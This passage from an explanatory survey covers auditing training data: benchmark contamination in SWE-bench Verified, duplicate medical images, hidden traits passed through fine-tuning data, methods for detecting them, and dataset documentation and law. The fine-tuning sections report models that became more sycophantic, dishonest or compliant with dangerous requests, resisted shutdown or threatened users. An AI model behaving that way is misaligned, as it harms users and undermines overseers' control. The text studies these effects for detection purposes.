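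### Finding test items in the training data

Someone who reads only the training set can't see contamination, because a copied test item is usually a good training example. When there are millions of documents to compare with the test set, an algorithm has to find the matches, and people can then judge them.

A common method for text is overlap matching. The auditor cuts each test item into overlapping sequences of a fixed number of words and searches the training data for each sequence. Suppose a test contains the riddle "A farmer has 17 sheep and all but 9 run away", followed by a question about how many are left. The sentence has 11 words, so it has seven sequences of five words, starting with "a farmer has 17 sheep" and "farmer has 17 sheep and". Five of the seven also appear on a web page in the training data that contains the sentence "A farmer has 17 sheep and all but 9 die". An auditor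 who flags every item with at least half of its sequences in one document would flag this one for review.

Suppose another page says "Of the farmer's 17 sheep, only 9 stayed". It describes the same situation and may give the same answer, but it shares no five-word sequence with the test item. A French translation would not match either. Shorter sequences don't solve the problem, because a news report about a road accident might also contain "17 sheep", the phrase the two English versions share. People would have to read through huge numbers of false matches if the sequences were very short, and changing a single word could hide a copy if they were very long.

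Comparing representations, as SelfClean does with images, can find some paraphrases, and also translations if the model handles both languages. It will also pair the riddle with a different one about 12 goats. Someone then has to decide whether seeing one riddle would give away the answer to the other, which depends on what the test should measure.

If reviewers confirm before training that the training data contains a test item, they can delete the copy. After training, they can remove the item from the test or report the score with and without it. Someone should read the match first, because a famous quotation that appears in both the test and the training data may be harmless, while a page with both the question and its answer is not.

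The dermatology study removed one photograph at random from each confirmed pair of duplicates but left suspected label errors in the test sets. SelfClean had chosen which labels the experts saw, so correcting only those labels could unfairly favour models similar to SelfClean's own network.

Duplicates can inflate a classifier's score. Many of those in Fitzpatrick17k exist because its source websites show the same picture on several pages or offer a thumbnail of it. About 95% of the images flagged in this collection were near-duplicates. Gröger and colleagues repeatedly split the collection at random into training and test sets and removed the flagged images from the test set. This lowered the F1 score of a classifier that copies the labels of the most similar training images by 4.1 percentage points. The score of a second classifier, which does not look up individual training images, fell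 by 0.6 points.

Records of where images came from do not always prevent near-duplicates from ending up on both sides of the split. PAD-UFES-20, a collection of skin photographs, gives each lesion a number, so a team could keep all the pictures of one lesion on the same side. Three dermatologists checked the 200 most similar pairs and unanimously confirmed 56 as near-duplicates. The lesion numbers were wrong in 32% of those 56 pairs.

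### Exposure and faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified

A model's score can be unreliable because the model has seen the test items or because the test is faulty. SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, has both problems. It consists of 500 bug reports and requests from open-source Python projects. For each one, a model has to change the project's code, and automatic tests check whether the change works.

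People had reviewed these tasks carefully. According to *RoboBugBench* (2026), 93 annotators checked 1,699 tasks from an earlier version and flagged 61.1% for unfair tests; 500 tasks remained. OpenAI published these 500 in 2024, and companies widely used them to report their models' progress.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) withdrew that support for two reasons. The first reason was faulty tests. OpenAI reviewed the tasks that models often failed, 27.6% of the benchmark, and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. That is at least 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark. The second reason was contamination, because models may have trained on the tasks and their solutions. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, which tracks results on the benchmark, now marks it as flawed too.

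A test that rejects correct solutions makes a model look less capable than it is, while training on the solution makes it look more capable. When both faults are present, a model that has memorized the original code could pass a test that accepts only the original programmer's approach, while a better programmer who solved the problem differently would fail.

In the training data, the solution to each task would look like any other correct change to a public project. Outsiders usually can't search a company's training data, so they look for signs of memorization in the model's output.

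*Cross-Context Verification* (2026) selects three tasks with signs of exposure and, as a separate group, three tasks with faulty tests. GPT-5.2 had reportedly reproduced the solution to one task in the first group word for word. For one task in the second group, even the official solution fails. These are hand-picked examples, so they don't show how common either fault is. Word-for-word reproduction is strong evidence that a model has seen a solution, but a model that writes something different may have seen it too.

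*BenchChecker* (2026) estimates how much exposure raises scores. Excluding the tasks it identified as contaminated lowered the success rates of the ten leading entries on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11.8%. On Multi-SWE-bench, a related benchmark with harder tasks, the drop was up to 55.9%. On SWE-bench Verified, the drop was more than 20% for tasks rated at one to four hours of work and less than 10% for shorter ones. *BenchChecker* suggests that models rely more on memory when a bug is difficult. Seven of the ten entries on SWE-bench Verified used models from the Claude 4 family, which newer models have replaced, so the figures may not hold for current systems.

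OpenAI's audit was a form of machine-ranked review, because models' failures determined which tasks people read. The 93 annotators had already looked for tests that reject correct solutions, yet at least 16% of the remaining tasks had this fault, assuming both reviews applied the same standard. Knowing where models failed helped the later reviewers find faults the earlier ones had missed.

But a list of failures does little to reveal tests that accept wrong solutions, because a model that passes such a test appears to have succeeded. The original annotators had not checked for this fault either. *RoboBugBench* cites later work in which 77% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified had at least one incorrect solution that passed the tests. To find such tests, reviewers would also have to read the solutions that passed.

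## Fine-tuning data whose effects readers do not foresee

Developers usually train a chatbot first on a very large body of text, then on a much smaller set of examples of how it should behave. This second stage is called fine-tuning. Some examples pair a prompt with an answer to imitate. Others are preference data, in which a person or program has compared two answers to the same prompt and marked the better one. Training on these makes answers like the preferred one more likely.

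A person can read a fine-tuning example in full, find nothing wrong with it, and still not know how training on a thousand like it will affect a model. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* lists several cases. Training on insecure computer code made models behave badly in conversations unrelated to code. Training on outdated bird names made a model act as if it lived in the nineteenth century. According to Anthropic, a business-skills dataset made its deployed model Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest.

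An unintended cue in a set of X-rays predicts a label, so an auditor can count how often the two occur together. Fine-tuning prompts and answers have no such label, and a side effect of training on them may concern a subject that none of the examples mention.

### Traits that pass through unrelated text

In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues reported an extreme case, which they called subliminal learning. They used a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, to tell a language model that it loved owls. This "teacher" model then continued lists of numbers. The researchers removed any output that referred to the trait and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model, the "student", on the rest. According to *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026), the student chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before.

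*From Data to Behavior* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives a pair of examples that show how little evidence of a model's preference a reader can find in its output. When asked to extend the list 195, 323, 338, an ordinary model wrote 355, 374, 393, and a model told to love pandas wrote 343, 358, 373.

Few developers train chatbots on lists of numbers, so Gisler and colleagues tested ordinary prose. They had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano paraphrase 1,000 sentences on subjects such as microscopes and software updates, with instructions to preserve the meaning exactly. Some of these teacher models had a system prompt about loving a certain animal, and a neutral teacher had no system prompt. Another language model scored each paraphrase for faithfulness from 0 to 1, and the researchers discarded any that scored 0.95 or less or contained words related to the animal. They then fine-tuned copies of GPT-4.1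 nano on 10,000 paraphrases from each teacher and asked them about their favourite animals.

Students of the dolphin-loving teacher named dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than students of the neutral teacher did. The difference was 11.1 points for eagles and between two and three points for elephants and wolves. For owls, it was not statistically significant.

The researchers also had the dolphin-loving teacher paraphrase insults, such as "Dolphins are vicious bullies who terrorize other sea-creatures." Its students still came to prefer dolphins, by 18.1 points, which is the opposite of what someone who read the data for its attitude to dolphins would predict. Neutral paraphrases of the same insults produced no significant change, so frequent mentions of dolphins did not cause the effect.

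Gisler and colleagues looked for words that were more common in paraphrases from teachers with a trait, such as a love of dolphins, than in neutral ones. One candidate was "wave", which appeared five times in the dolphin-loving teacher's 10,000 paraphrases and once in the neutral ones. A person reading 300 of them would probably miss it. The evidence that the paraphrases were faithful comes mainly from language models. A second model rejected about 2% of the paraphrases of unrelated sentences that the first had accepted, and the researchers inspected flagged cases. No human readers checked the paraphrases systematically, so a slight slant in the wording remains possible.

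### Disputes over the cause

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect depends on a low-cost method of fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning adjusts all of a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. LoRA leaves them fixed and learns a small correction to each matrix of weights W₀:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA.

B and A are thin matrices, r is their shared dimension (the rank), and α controls the size of the correction. For a 4,000-by-4,000 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts 16 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 8 adjusts 64,000.

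Nief and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored cats. The share of Qwen's answers that named cats rose from 9.5% before training to 39.0% after LoRA fine-tuning at rank 8. The share was only 10.6% at rank 64 and 1.2% at rank 256, and the effect disappeared with full fine-tuning.

The effect also depended on the system prompt. In one experiment with a teacher model that favored wolves, the student model was trained with a system prompt saying that it was ChatGPT. The student named wolves in 97.9% of its answers under that prompt, but in 0.9% under Qwen's usual one. A developer who tested the student with a different system prompt from the one used in training could miss the trait.

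Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, think the trait gets into the numbers mostly through accidental connections in the teacher model's weights, rather than through links a reader could conceivably spot. An example of a link a reader might spot is a cat-loving model writing more nines because cats are said to have nine lives. The student can pick up the trait because it started as a copy of the teacher and has the same connections.

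To test this, they added random noise to the weights of two models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, and used each noisy copy as both teacher and student. If meaningful associations carried the trait, the noise should have weakened the effect. Instead, the effect became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama. The researchers acknowledge that they tried only one version of this experiment and that it does not prove noise causes the effect in unaltered models.

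Results for Llama 3.1 8B differ. Nief and colleagues found almost no transfer, while Hadley and Gultepe raised the model's preference for the target animals to nearly 100%. Both used LoRA, but Hadley and Gultepe trained on 30,000 examples instead of 10,000 and tuned the settings for each model.

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) may explain part of the disagreement. Hu, Koyejo and Potts also saw little transfer in Llama models with the usual method. Transfer appeared when they added 16 meaningless tokens to the student's system prompt, and also when they trained only the embedding matrix, the part of a model that turns tokens into numbers. The embedding experiment trained the matrix directly rather than through LoRA, so calling the effect a LoRA artifact is too strong. There is much better evidence that the effect depends heavily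 on the training setup.

It is also unclear whether the LoRA argument applies to the paraphrases, because Gisler and colleagues fine-tuned their models through OpenAI's service, and OpenAI does not disclose its fine-tuning method.

Hadley and Gultepe write that paraphrasing a dataset destroys the hidden signal. This is compatible with the seemingly contradictory claim by Gisler and colleagues if the effect depends on who does the paraphrasing. A teacher model with the trait can add a signal when it rewords a neutral sentence, even though rewording can remove a signal that a dataset already has.

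*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students often acquire traits related to the teacher's, and that similar traits emerge together early in training before their effects diverge. This result is harder to explain with the noise account, because if the links were close to random, data from a tiger-loving teacher would have no particular reason to resemble data from a lion-loving one. An audit that tests only for the teacher's own trait can miss these related traits.

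These disputes matter for estimating how often traits spread in practice, but they make little difference to someone reading the data, because on either account the examples contain nothing a reader could be expected to recognise. Gisler and colleagues suggest that developers should instead track which model wrote the data and test that model for unwanted traits.

### Predicting a trait from average activations

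Wang and colleagues tried to predict the effect of a dataset without training on it. When a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called activations. The method runs the untrained model on the training examples, records the activations at the last token of each, and averages them separately for every layer. It then asks the same model test questions, such as "What is your favourite animal?", and adds the average to its activations while it answers:

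new activation = original activation + α × average activation of the training data.

The scaling factor α sets how strongly the data influence the answer. If the model now names pandas more often, the method predicts that training on the data would have a similar effect.

The researchers tested datasets from teachers with four hidden preferences. They measured how often Qwen3-14B's responses mentioned the preferred animal, leader or place.

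| Hidden preference | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The predictions for pandas and the United Kingdom were fairly close. For Reagan, the method predicted the right direction but greatly underestimated the effect, and for New York it predicted the wrong direction. Training on ordinary data with no hidden preference also lowered New York's share, to 0.8%, so the hidden preference probably did not cause most of the drop. But the method did not predict the drop for either dataset.

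Even the good predictions are less impressive because Wang and colleagues tried values of α from 0 to 8 and reported the best result. In their tests on Reagan with small samples of the data, an α of 2 gave predictions between 17.6% and 21.4%. With an α of 3, the predictions fell to between 0% and 11.6%, because too large a value makes the model write nonsense. The paper's appendix describes the rule as taking the largest value at which the answers remain coherent. An auditor who didn't know the outcome could follow that rule, but could not pick the value that best matched the outcome.

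For pandas, the method took 449 seconds of computing time, compared with 2,519 for fine-tuning. But an auditor has to suspect a preference for Reagan before asking about favourite leaders. The datasets also consisted entirely of examples from biased teachers, whereas a real dataset would probably mix these with other examples.

Wang and colleagues compared their method with a keyword search and with GPT-4o as a judge. The judge's instructions explained subliminal learning, named Reagan, and listed possible signs such as folksy storytelling. Both approaches scored zero on all four datasets. Human annotators and language models had already screened the data to remove anything related to the preference, which makes the zeros less surprising. The result shows that data can pass such screening and still change a model, but it does not show how often screening fails on ordinary data.

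The paper also states that human annotators cannot reliably identify these risks. But neither its main text nor its appendix reports a test of annotators, so the paper gives no estimate of how many such datasets people would miss.

Hadley and Gultepe's results are a reason for further doubt. They compared average activations on 512 examples from biased teachers with the averages on 512 ordinary examples and found no trace of the preferred animal. But they used different models, and all their data were lists of numbers. The Reagan, New York and United Kingdom datasets contain short answers to ordinary prompts, and Gisler and colleagues note that associations with the trait can survive filtering in this kind of data. The activations on these datasets may reflect some of those associations, and a reader who compared many of the answers with ordinary ones might notice them too.

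### Recovering the teacher's instructions

Hu and colleagues developed a method that does not require the auditor to guess the trait. It searches for the system prompt that makes the model most likely to produce the training data. For a large dataset that a model wrote under a hidden prompt, the average loss (how badly the model predicts the data) under a candidate prompt s is

loss(s) = H + D(s).

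H measures the randomness in the teacher's answers and does not depend on s. D(s), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the answers expected under s differ from the teacher's. It is zero when they match and positive otherwise. The original prompt therefore has the lowest loss, and under mild assumptions no other prompt has a loss as low.

Searching every possible prompt is impractical, so the method, called SALVE, starts with a prompt made of numbers instead of words and adjusts the numbers until the model predicts the data as well as possible. It then asks the model to repeat its system prompt in words. The model writes many candidate answers sentence by sentence, and SALVE keeps those that best predict the training data.

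Eighteen of 20 runs on number lists from teacher models with a preference for cats, dogs, eagles or owls produced a prompt naming the right animal. One prompt described an assistant with "a profound love for cats". For comparison, GPT-5.4-mini was given examples from the data and proposed prompts over many rounds, with feedback on how well its earlier proposals had done. It did not name the animal in any of 20 runs. One of its suggestions for the cat data, a "strict numeric puzzle solver", reasonably describes what the examples look like.

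SALVE recovered the animal even from datasets that did not change the student. A positive result therefore shows that the data contain a trace of the trait, but not that training will transmit it. When the researchers diluted the data with unrelated numbers, SALVE began to identify the animal at about the same level of dilution at which training began to affect the student.

The method was less reliable when the researchers had biased the teacher by altering its activations instead of giving it a prompt. A short text may be unable to describe all the effects of such data on a model.

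Hu and colleagues also tested SALVE on real preference data. An algorithm had selected 25,000 of 740,000 answer pairs because they agreed with a prompt about flattery, although individual pairs appeared unrelated to it. Training on these pairs made five models more sycophantic. SALVE recovered prompts from the same pairs, including one about complimenting people that went on to mention being "very judgmental about carbs". Another language model read each recovered prompt and guessed how training would change behaviour. For most of the models, at least one of three runs led to mostly correct guesses, while prompts recovered from randomly selected pairs almost never did.

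### Ranking examples and describing preferences

A developer who already suspects that training data will cause a particular trait can look for the examples most likely to cause it. *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for doing this. A model answers questions under instructions that encourage the trait and under instructions that discourage it, and the difference between its average activations in the two cases gives a direction associated with the trait. The method then compares each training answer with the answer the model would have given by itself, and ranks the examples by how much further the training answer lies along that direction.

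After a language-model judge had removed examples that openly displayed a trait, fine-tuning on the remaining examples from real chat logs that ranked high for the trait still strengthened it. For example, some requests for romantic role play ranked high for sycophancy, though a reader looking for flattery would probably not have marked them.

Xiao and Aranguri (2026), working with the interpretability company Goodfire, trace a model's learned behaviour back to its training data. They compare the change in activations behind the behaviour with the difference between the preferred and rejected answers in each training pair, then rank the pairs by how similar the two directions are. They used this method on the open model OLMo 2, which had learned to comply with dangerous requests when they were followed by a harmless formatting instruction. Removing the highest-ranked pairs and retraining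 reduced the behaviour by more than half, and the ranking worked better than one from a language-model judge. However, the method can only be used after a model has been trained and has acquired the behaviour.

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (2026) describes what people reward in preference data without starting from a list of suspected traits. Its method represents the difference between two answers as a list of numbers and trains a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks such lists into a small number of recurring features. A language model describes each feature in words, and a statistical model estimates how the feature affects people's choices.

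Across seven datasets, a few readable features accounted for most of what an unrestricted model could predict about people's choices. Reddit users rewarded jokes and informality, which annotators in some other datasets disliked. Visitors to Arena, a website for comparing chatbots, tended to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic answers. Relabelling the harmful examples improved safety by 37% without reducing general performance.

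A reader could easily miss this tendency, since any single vote against a refusal may be reasonable. But once the method has described the pattern, a person can read the relevant pairs and decide whether the tendency is a fault.

### Researchers and language models as readers

*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* directly compares human experts with a language model. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues built thousands of datasets, each with about 150 prompts and answers, that made a model more likely to show one of eight behaviours, including resisting shutdown, threatening the user and encouraging drunk driving. They used algorithms to search for datasets that looked natural and whose effects were hard for language models to predict.

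In the study, 25 machine-learning researchers read datasets from a selection of 64 and predicted which of the eight behaviours each dataset would cause. They saw ten examples at first and could open the rest. The team excluded four people who failed an attention check, which left 168 predictions.

| Which answers count as correct | Random guessing | Researchers | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any behaviour that the dataset caused | 50% | 63% | 86% |
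| Only the behaviour the dataset was built to cause | 12.5% | 21% | 57% |

The more generous scoring overstates how well both the researchers and GPT-5.6 Sol did. About 67% of the datasets made the fine-tuned model more likely to resist shutdown, so a person who always gave that answer would have outscored the researchers. GPT-5.6 Sol often gave that answer when it missed the intended behaviour. Under the stricter scoring, which is more informative, GPT-5.6 Sol was right more than twice as often as the researchers.

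The researchers did not seem careless. They took a median of 2.6 minutes per dataset and looked beyond the first ten examples in 35% of cases. Their accuracy also rose with their stated confidence. They did best, at 24 percentage points above chance, on the datasets whose effects language models had also found easy to predict. On the hardest datasets, they scored five points above chance.

One fine-tuning dataset includes questions about arithmetic and a tofu stir-fry, and an assistant's answer that there is "absolutely no need" to brown sausages before baking them. A model trained on this data told a user who asked about driving home after two glasses of wine that they definitely could. The reassuring tone may have carried over from cooking to driving, though the study did not test this explanation. Someone reading the data might notice the tone and still not predict the model's answer about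 driving after drinking.

The team chose the datasets partly because their effects were hard to predict, and many of the effects were weak, so these results do not mean that experts would miss most side effects in ordinary fine-tuning data. With one dataset, the effect was a threat to the user, which appeared in response to only three of 96 test prompts. Some effects did not reappear when the team trained on the same data again. Failing to foresee such a rare change is a much smaller mistake than overlooking the chest drains in ChestXray14.

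The team built the datasets using a small model with 1.7 billion parameters, but 72% of them also affected all five other models it tested. Of the datasets whose effects none of three language-model judges had predicted correctly, 53% affected all five.

Language models did much worse at predicting whether a problem would occur at all. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) assembled more than 5,000 questions about 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of failure, such as deception and sycophancy. Forecasters estimate the probability that fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset will clearly increase a given failure. The researchers measured each failure by how often a model chose the bad answer in 200 multiple-choice questions.

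Leading language models given 100 training examples predicted failures with AUCs between 0.48 and 0.65. GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8% of the time on a set where half of the possible failures occurred, which is no better than chance. In the study with human researchers, the same model was told that each dataset caused at least one of eight behaviours and only had to choose between them. A developer inspecting a new dataset does not have that information.

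Chen and colleagues got better forecasts by splitting up the task. A language model with search tools explores a dataset of 1,000 examples, typically reading 100 to 200 of them, and writes a short report on any harmful patterns. A model then uses the report to score how consistently the data encourage the failure in question and how broadly they encourage bad behaviour in general. A simple statistical model combines these scores with how often that failure emerged in earlier training runs and how prone the model being trained was to it before fine-tuning. The combined forecast had an AUC of 0.80 on held-out models and datasets.

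Of the two scores from the report, the one for general bad behaviour accounted for nearly all of the predictive power. The system may therefore be better at detecting that a dataset will cause trouble than at predicting what kind. Many of the test datasets also contained flawed answers that the researchers had written or inserted on purpose, which probably makes these datasets easier to detect than ones in which every answer is harmless.

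The scores also helped a language model find harmful examples that OpenAI's fine-tuning filter had missed. Chen and colleagues used the scores to remove examples from UltraChat, a real fine-tuning dataset. Models trained on the remaining data usually chose fewer bad answers in the multiple-choice test, but in open-ended conversations they behaved little better than models trained on all the data.

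## Datasheets, data cards and disclosure rules

Some facts about a dataset can't be recovered by reading it, so someone has to record them. Examples include a hospital's rule for labelling films, the sample answers shown to crowd workers, and which model wrote the fine-tuning data, which Gisler and colleagues advise developers to track. Researchers have designed standard forms for recording such facts, and lawmakers have begun to require some of this information.

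### What the forms ask

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) borrowed the idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet of test results and recommended uses. The datasheet is a list of questions that a dataset's creators answer in prose. One is about defects: "Are there any errors, sources of noise, or redundancies in the dataset?" The questions about collection are more useful for finding confounds. They include "What mechanisms or procedures were used to collect the data", how the team validated those procedures, who did the work, and over what period. For example, if a reader learns that a set of X-ray films came from two hospitals, they know before opening any of the films to sort them by hospital.

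Gebru and colleagues want creators to read the datasheet questions before collecting any data, while they can still change their plans. A team that has to write down that all its infected patients will come from one source and all its uninfected patients from another may notice the problem in time. Gebru and colleagues oppose automating the answers for the same reason. But none of their questions covers whether collection differed between labels, and that difference makes a hospital or a scanner a confound.

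Bender and Friedman proposed data statements, a similar form for language data, in 2018. A data statement records who wrote or spoke the text, in what variety of the language and in what situation, and who annotated it. Pushkarna and colleagues at Google developed data cards, which also serve readers outside machine learning, such as lawyers and product designers. *Data Cards* (2022) reports that the experts the team consulted couldn't name an example of exemplary documentation but quickly produced examples of bad documentation. Hugging Face, a website where developers share datasets and models, has a template called a dataset card, which includes a heading for known limitations and gives annotation artifacts as an example.

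### A datasheet for liver scans

*AMPLIFAI* (Kulkarni, Shah and colleagues, 2026) answers the datasheet questions for 590 CT studies of the liver. Each study has up to four series of images, one taken before the patient receives a contrast dye and the others at set times afterwards. Radiologists assigned the most suspicious lesion to one of seven categories on the standard LI-RADS scale. The studies come from four public collections: 306 from a hospital in Chongqing, 199 from Warsaw, 45 from Houston and 40 from a group of North American centres.

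Some of the answers would help anyone who inspects the scans. The team based the categories only on the lesion's size and three visible features, and ignored secondary signs that radiologists normally consider. A radiologist who disagrees with a label can therefore check whether it is wrong by the dataset's own definition. RVL-CDIP's creators never provided such a definition. The team also kept each patient's scans together, in either the training data or the validation data.

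The hospital is an obvious possible confound, but Kulkarni and colleagues count scans by collection and by category in separate tables, so a reader can't tell whether the hospital predicts the category. The category counts add up to 520, which leaves 70 scans. These are probably the scans without a lesion, which the team included as normal cases. Three of the collections consist of patients with hepatocellular carcinoma, the most common liver cancer, so most of the 70 probably came from Chongqing. If all of them did, labeling every Chongqing scan normal would detect normal scans with an AUC of 0.77 without using any information from the liver.

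The models trained on the data so far are given an outline of the lesion, so they don't need to detect whether there is one. But the hospital could also predict the categories they do need to distinguish, such as the category of 129 lesions that look malignant but not specifically like hepatocellular carcinoma.

Missing series are another possible cue. The last series after the injection is absent from 139 studies, and a model can detect that as easily as it can detect the missing temperatures in the intensive care records. Kulkarni and colleagues don't break down the missing series by hospital or category either.

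The datasheet also contains facts that looking at the scans would not reveal. A neural network drew initial outlines of the three features, and the radiologists corrected them. The team retrained the network as corrected scans accumulated, so the initial outlines for early and late scans came from different versions of it. If the radiologists worked through one hospital at a time, the quality of the outlines could vary by hospital, but the datasheet doesn't give the order. Both annotators of each scan worked from such outlines, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had each drawn the outlines from scratch. The team also converted the files from two of the collections to a new format, which could have left traces that are invisible on a screen but that readers can test for once they know about the conversion.

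Other answers are less helpful. Kulkarni and colleagues list many sources of noise, including differences in slice thickness and image processing between scanner manufacturers. But when asked whether anything about the data's composition or collection might affect future uses, they answered "No." They also wrote "All instances are complete", although elsewhere they say that some studies lack a series. Gebru and colleagues had worded the questions to discourage yes-or-no answers.

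The scans are part of a public competition, and the organisers will test entries on private scans from their own institution. That test is more likely than the datasheet to expose a model that relies on cues about which hospital a scan came from.

### How much creators write down

AMPLIFAI is unusually well documented. Lang Oreamuno, Khan and colleagues (2023), in *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets*, found that only 28% of the 6,758 datasets on Hugging Face in July 2022 had a card with any content. They then read a random sample of 321 cards. Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin (2025), in *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories*, checked the download pages of 100 popular datasets on four websites, including Hugging Face. Arda, Yavuz and colleagues (2026), in *CroissantMiner*, instead looked at papers that introduce datasets.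 For 102 of these papers, human annotators checked which of 30 standard items the text reported.

| Information given | Lang Oreamuno and colleagues: 321 cards | Rondina and colleagues: 100 download pages | Arda and colleagues: 102 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the creators collected the data | 17% | 53% | 100% |
| When they collected it | not reported | 19% | 26% |
| Who labelled or processed it | 12% | 11% | 43% |
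| Known biases | 9% | 3% | 74% |

The rows are only roughly comparable, because each study defined the items differently. For example, the 17% and 9% for cards refer to whole sections on the dataset's creation and on considerations for its use. Still, papers appear to be much more informative than the datasets' download pages. The 102 papers were also a favourable selection. In another 500, which a language model read without human checks, 49% mentioned biases. An item counts as reported even if the creators wrote very little about it.

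The collection date is easy to record and would alert readers to changes in equipment or labelling rules, yet about three quarters of the papers omit it. Rondina and colleagues also found descriptions of errors or noise for only 8% to 28% of the datasets on three of the websites. None of the 100 pages had pair plots, which chart how two variables in the data relate to each other.

Yang, Liang and Zou (2024), in *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, counted 24,065 datasets on Hugging Face in March 2023. The 31% that had a card with content accounted for 95% of downloads. Of the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86% had cards with some text in all five recommended sections. But the section on biases, limitations and social impact made up only 2.1% of the text in these 100 cards, so even the cards of popular datasets contain little about possible confounds. Hugging Face now has more than 500,000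 public datasets, and these proportions may have changed.

One reason for the gaps is that documentation takes work that employers seldom reward. Reynolds-Cuéllar, Wong-Villacres and colleagues (2026), in *From Reflection to Repair*, reviewed 59 publications about documentation tools and concluded that the tools leave the work to individuals without support from their organisations. They cite research in which people who prepare data for language models put scale and cost first. Research on whether the forms work is also limited. CDT (2024), a US policy organisation, found 37 proposed methods for documenting AI data, models and systems, but only 21 empirical studies of their effects and difficulties.

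NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, now requires authors who submit a dataset to supply a machine-readable file describing its collection, labelling and biases. Arda and colleagues tested whether language models could fill in such files from the authors' papers. The models were far from reliable on the longer answers, which require combining information from several parts of a paper. Even a perfect system could only copy what the authors had written, and would not make them reconsider how they collected the data.

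A detailed description can also omit something important. Paullada and colleagues discuss a team that rebuilt ImageNet by following its documented procedure and using photographs from the same period. The new dataset had different statistical properties, mainly because of how the team combined several workers' votes into one label. Changing the level of agreement required for a label produced a very different dataset.

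### Whether a datasheet helps people notice a problem

Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, ran a related experiment. She asked 23 machine-learning engineers to plan a face-recognition system for a chain of jewellery shops, and to think aloud for about 25 minutes while they looked at the materials. All of them received 171 sample photographs, which Boyd had chosen so that 89% showed people who appeared white and 71% showed men. She also gave 11 of the engineers, selected at random, a datasheet stating that the source of the photographs was heavily white and male.

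Seven of the 11 engineers with a datasheet raised an ethical issue while thinking aloud, compared with four of the 12 without. If the datasheet had no effect, random assignment would still favour its group by at least this much about 15% of the time. Four of the seven raised their first issue while reading the datasheet, which is better evidence that it prompted them. The gap narrowed in the interview that followed, and by the time Boyd asked directly about ethics, eight engineers with a datasheet and seven without had raised an issue.

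The result for the planted skew is weaker. Five engineers with the datasheet mentioned biased training data unprompted, and so did four without it, although the first group could practically read the answer in the datasheet. One engineer without a datasheet looked at the photographs and described them as "almost uniformly distributed". The sessions took place in July 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, when racial bias was probably on many participants' minds.

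Boyd measured attention to ethics, and a shortage of some groups in a dataset is a different problem from a cue that predicts the label. To find a confound in medical data, for example, an engineer might have to read in the datasheet that the data came from several hospitals, suspect that the disease was more common in one of them, and check. An experiment could test whether a datasheet helps inspectors do this by planting a cue in the data and giving half of them a datasheet that describes the collection without mentioning the cue.

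### What the law requires

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to a duty to inspect. It applies to high-risk systems, which include many medical devices and tools for screening job applicants. Developers must examine their training, validation and test data for biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to unlawful discrimination. They must also take measures to detect and reduce these biases. The data must be representative enough for the system's purpose and, as far as possible, free of errors.

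The article does not specify how to examine the data, so it doesn't require anyone to read individual examples. A developer could presumably comply with an automated audit, a manual inspection or both. The duty covers the stamp in the two-hospital example, because a detector that relies on it could endanger patients. The duty would not obviously cover a harmless artifact in a set of film reviews. A separate annex requires technical documentation of the data's origin, selection, labelling and cleaning, which it calls "datasheets".

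Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the rules for most high-risk systems were to apply from August 2026, and those for systems in regulated products such as medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed later dates, so the original ones may no longer apply.

Article 53 places a different duty on companies that offer general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. They must publish a summary of their training content, following an official template. This has applied to new models since August 2025, and companies have until August 2027 to comply for older ones. The template mainly covers kinds and sources of data, such as the websites from which a company collected the most text. A company can complete it without anyone having read any of the documents.

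California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, also requires developers to release documentation of the general composition, origin and processing of their training data, as Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues summarise it. The law covers generative AI, and developers must disclose, among other things, the type of labels, the dates of collection and whether they cleaned the data. A developer who did no cleaning can comply by disclosing that. At the federal level, the same review found no concrete rules on which form to use and no body that checks compliance.

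### Describing a dataset and testing it

The main objection to all these forms is that creators can fill them in truthfully and still miss a serious defect. *AI Data Development* (2025) criticises datasheets for concentrating on documentation without quantitative assessment, and proposes scoring datasets instead. Gebru and colleagues concede part of this, writing that a datasheet is not meant as "verification or proof of a dataset's composition". Toufah and colleagues found by testing the KAU-BCMD mammogram files that the image dimensions reveal the diagnosis, which a truthful datasheet could have left out.

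Documentation helps because many tests, such as G-AUDIT and Badgeley and colleagues' matching of hip X-rays, work only on recorded attributes. Sometimes a description alone can alert people to a possible problem, as a description of the two parts of the CMMD mammograms could have done.

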